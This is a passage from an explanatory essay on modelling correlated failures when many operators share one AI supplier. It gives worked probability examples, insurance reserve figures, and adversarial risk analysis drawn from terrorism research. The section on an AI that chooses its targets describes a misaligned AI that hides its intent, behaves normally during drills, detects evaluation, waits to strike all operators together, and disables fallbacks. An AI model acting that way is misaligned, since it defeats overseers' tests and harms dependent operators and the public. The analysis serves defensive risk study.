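The expected number of failures is still 0.2. But with 80% in place of 2%, the formula above gives a 99.4% chance that at least five operators fail in a year with the faulty update. The chance of five or more failures in any given year is therefore

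1% × 99.4% = 0.99%

Other years add only about 6 in 100 million. Five or more failures would happen about once a century, roughly 13,000 times as often as in the independent case.

If the faulty update stops each operator with a probability of only 10%, the chance of five or more failures in a faulty year is 0.163%. Multiplying by the 1% chance of a faulty year gives 1.6 in 100,000, and including other years raises the total to 1.7 in 100,000. The table gives more cases, with each operator's total failure probability fixed at 2%.

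| Chance that the shared fault stops a given operator | At least one operator fails | Five or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | 18.3% | 0.00007% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 0.0017% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 0.62% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 0.99% |

As usual with positive dependence, the chance of at least one failure falls as the chance of a mass failure rises. This makes past experience misleading. Ten years without a failure have a 27% chance in the most dangerous case and a 13% chance if the failures are independent, so a regulator should see such a decade as evidence for the dangerous case rather than as a sign of safety.

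A careful chain gives the same answer in two steps: the supplier releases a faulty update (1%), and at least five operators fail as a result (99.4%). Following Carlsmith's advice to make a shared factor its own premise would produce this chain. The systemic model has the advantage of making the analyst consider the ten operators together, which someone working on one hospital's chain has no reason to do.

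Neither calculation results in anything close to a global catastrophe. Five operators in one country could fail without causing many deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the other steps.

### Reserves, suppliers and fallbacks

The difference in the tail (the rare years with many failures) matters to anyone who has to pay for those years. If an insurer pays $10 million for each failure, its expected claims are $2 million a year in every row of the table. To cover its claims in 99.5% of years, it needs $20 million if failures are independent and $80 million if the shared fault stops each operator with probability 80%. This is why *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) treats dependence on a few AI suppliers as a special problem. An insurer may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price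 a fault that reaches all its customers at once.

Covering more customers does not help if they all use the same model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that the average loss in the worst years cannot fall below a certain level, however many AI agents share a model. In this example, with a very large number of operators, an average of 17% would fail in the worst 5% of years, compared with 2% if failures were independent.

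Using different suppliers helps, but having only two gives limited protection against five or more failures. Suppose two suppliers each serve five operators and each has an independent 1% chance of a faulty update. The chance of five or more failures falls only from 0.99% to 0.71%, because either supplier's fault can stop all five of its customers. The chance of eight or more falls from 0.68% to 0.007%. With five suppliers serving two operators each, the chance of five or more failures is only about 4 in 100,000.

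These gains depend on the suppliers' faults being independent, but experiments have found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a fifth of each supplier's faults also affected all the other models, the chance of five or more failures would be at least about 0.2%, however many suppliers there were.

Fallbacks can reduce the risk more. Suppose each operator with a single shared supplier has a manual procedure that works in seven out of eight cases when the supplier's update is faulty. The chance that a faulty update stops a given operator then falls from 80% to 10%. For one operator considered alone, the procedure cuts the risk of failure from 2% to 1.3%, which may not seem worth the cost, but for the group it cuts the chance of five or more failures about 600-fold.

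The fallbacks also have to be separate. If all ten operators relied on the same backup system, and it worked seven times out of eight, the chance of five or more failures would be 1% × 1/8 × 99.4%, or 0.12%, about 75 times as high as with ten separate procedures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most application developers keep backups with other AI providers ready to use. This should limit how many applications fail together, unless most of them switch to the same provider.

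### The quantity to measure

The chance of five or more failures depends much more on how likely a faulty update is to stop each operator than on how likely an update is to be faulty. Raising the chance of a faulty update from 1% to 2% doubles the chance of five or more failures. Raising the probability that a faulty update stops each operator from 10% to 80% increases the chance of five or more failures almost 600-fold. The analyst's main task is therefore to find out how likely an operator is to fail once the shared model has failed.

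Operators could measure this probability by switching the model off for a day and recording who has to stop work. Even if all ten kept working in one drill, the true probability of an operator having to stop could be as high as 26%, because all ten would then pass about 5% of the time. At 26%, the chance of five or more failures would be about 1 in 1,100. The drill would also miss faults that leave the model running but make its answers wrong.

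Suppliers and operators may not volunteer for such tests. Under the UK's Critical Third Parties regime, financial regulators can oversee suppliers that many firms depend on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) anticipates that major AI and cloud providers will come under this regime, which would let regulators ask for the test results.

The model needs so few figures because it assumes that all ten operators react to the fault in the same way. Estimating the dependence between each pair of operators separately would take 45 figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models avoid this work by assuming independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. It also warns that modelling dependence can introduce new figures so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling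 it. Modelling a single shared cause is a reasonable compromise when most of the dependence comes from one supplier.

### An AI that chooses its targets

Now suppose the shared model can plan, has a goal its operators would reject, and can choose which operators to stop and when. The 80% was a frequency that drills could estimate, but it now depends on the AI's goal and capabilities.

The AI might behave well for years and act only once it could stop all ten operators together. There would then be no earlier failures to base estimates on. It might also behave normally during a drill. Participants at the workshop raised a similar worry, that AI systems can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

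Cascade models do not cover an adversary who reacts to the defence, because failures in them spread by a fixed rule. Changing only how the first failures are chosen can greatly change the outcome. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* found that losing up to 2.5% of the internet's nodes at random left the typical distance between the others unchanged. But in a sample of the World Wide Web, removing the most connected 6.7% of pages broke the network into fragments. This is still a crude model of an adversary, because the attacker picks targets by a rule set in advance and never reacts to the defence.

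The analyst therefore needs a threat model in the strict sense. Chin points out that the phrase "threat modelling" implies someone who intends harm, and many AI risks involve no such intent. The phrase fits this scenario, so the analyst must ask what the AI is trying to achieve, what it can reach, what it knows about the defences, and how it would respond if they changed.

Using different suppliers may give little protection against a capable attacker. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that a single release, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, can change the risks everyone faces just by giving AI agents new abilities. An operator that had never used the new model could still be its target.

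### How risk analysts model intelligent opponents

Security analysts faced this problem after the terrorist attacks of 2001. A common formula for setting priorities in the United States was

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that this formula can direct money to the wrong places. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that multiplying the three is not an adequate way to estimate terrorism risk. The factors depend on one another, since attackers prefer targets that are poorly defended and valuable.

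Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how a risk estimate can become wrong once an attacker sees it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking avoids the top two, because defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. A capable AI could use a published risk assessment in the same way.

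An attacker can also learn things the defender does not know. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect fully against one attack, which would save 900,000 of those lives if that attack came, or partly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever came. Under a conventional analysis, the defender would protect only against B, since it looks more likely to succeed.

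But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Protecting only against B saves 60% × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Protecting partly against both saves 60% × 800,000 + 40% × 30% × 800,000, or 576,000, so it is the better defence against an attacker with this knowledge.

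In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) model the attacker's choice and the workings of the whole system together. The defender first decides what to protect. The attacker then picks the targets whose loss will do the most damage, and the operators run what is left as well as they can. The model can also include repairs over time.

Suppose two of the ten operators are hospitals that can take in each other's patients, so losing one does no harm but losing both does 20 units. A third is a water utility, and losing it does 9 units. The government can protect one of the three. If each fails independently 2% of the time, the expected harm is 0.18 units from the water utility and 0.008 from the two hospitals together, so protecting the water utility looks far better. But an attacker who can stop two operators would then hit both hospitals and do 20 units of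 harm. If the government protected one hospital instead, that attacker could do at most 9 units.

Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system perfectly, because a less capable one can do no more damage. This gives an upper limit on the damage but not its probability, and a government could not afford to prepare for the most capable attacker everywhere.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the defender assigns subjective probabilities to the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources, works out what each possible opponent would do, and chooses the defence that does best on average. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to threats from inside an organisation. This version is relevant here because the AI model already works inside all ten operators, as a dishonest employee would.

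Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI can stop two operators and an 80% chance that it can stop only one. Protecting the water utility leaves an expected harm of 4 units (20% × 20), because an AI that can stop only one hospital does no harm. Protecting a hospital leaves 9 units in either case. Protecting the water utility is therefore better until the chance that the AI can stop two operators reaches 45%, when the expected harm is also 9 units. Testing what the AI can do would help the government see when to switch.

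Brown and Cox would object to the 20%. They cite research that found experts' forecasts of what other countries and political leaders would do slightly less useful than random guesses. They prefer to list the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. For an AI that could plausibly stop two operators, this favours protecting a hospital. But developers can test an AI far more thoroughly than a government can test a terrorist group, so their estimates may deserve somewhat more trust.

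### Combined approaches for AI

Nagaraj and Lee combine the two kinds of model most explicitly. They treat an accidental fault in a shared model as a common cause, as in the ten-operator calculation. In their account of a deliberate attack, the chance of a shared failure is no longer fixed, because the attacker decides whether the shared model is worth attacking. It is the better target once the number of operators exceeds

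K* = (c_s + Π − c_o + λv) / (λM)

Here c_s is the cost of attacking the shared model, c_o is the cost of attacking one operator directly, and Π is the punishment the attacker expects for such a large attack. M is the harm done at each operator through the shared model, v is the harm from attacking one operator directly, and λ is how much the attacker values harm.

Suppose M and λ are 1, v is 2, c_s is 6, c_o is 1 and Π is 4. Then K* is 11, so the attacker does not attack a model with ten operators but does if two more adopt it. An attacker who does not fear punishment has a K* of 7 and would attack the model at ten operators. In the accidental version, the chance of a faulty update stays at 1% however many operators adopt the model.

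Past cyberattacks may therefore be a poor guide to the largest ones. Criminals seeking money carried out most of them, and such criminals have reasons to avoid targets that would provoke a government to retaliate. Nagaraj and Lee also find that better monitoring can push an attacker towards irreversible actions, such as completed payments. Their figures are illustrative, and the attackers they consider are people who use AI. For an AI with its own goals, an analyst would have to decide what replaces punishment as a deterrent, perhaps the prospect that its developers will shut it down.

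Thapa and colleagues combine the approaches qualitatively. In their example, an attacker tampers with a document that an AI assistant uses to help run an electricity grid. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation, and a tired operator accepts it. The change puts stress on neighbouring systems, while other automated tools reuse the same false information and delay the repair. An analyst needs a threat model to study the tampering and a systemic model to study how the failure spreads and why the repair is delayed.

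Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, separate a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, from the catalyst that triggers it, which could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. They think society is very unlikely to avoid such a catalyst forever. That is persuasive if the yearly chance stays constant, since a 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century. If safeguards cut that 1% by a tenth each year, the total would never exceed about 10%.

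We can combine the two models by adding a deliberate route to failure in the ten-operator case. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the shared model has a harmful goal, a 10% chance that it then has enough access to stop five operators, and a 50% chance that monitoring fails to prevent it. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% risk of deliberate failure, compared with 0.99% for accidents. Separate fallbacks cut the accidental risk to 0.0016%, so nearly all the remaining risk is deliberate. The fallbacks might not reduce the deliberate risk, because an AI that knew about them could disable them first.

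Stix and colleagues recommend limiting the model's permissions, which lowers both parts. A hospital's AI that can suggest a dose but not change one does less damage whether it is faulty or hostile. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether several risk models with different assumptions rank the safeguards in the same order, even if their estimates of the harm differ widely. They add that most risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. The 10% for access, in particular, would need updating whenever the operators gave the AI a new task.
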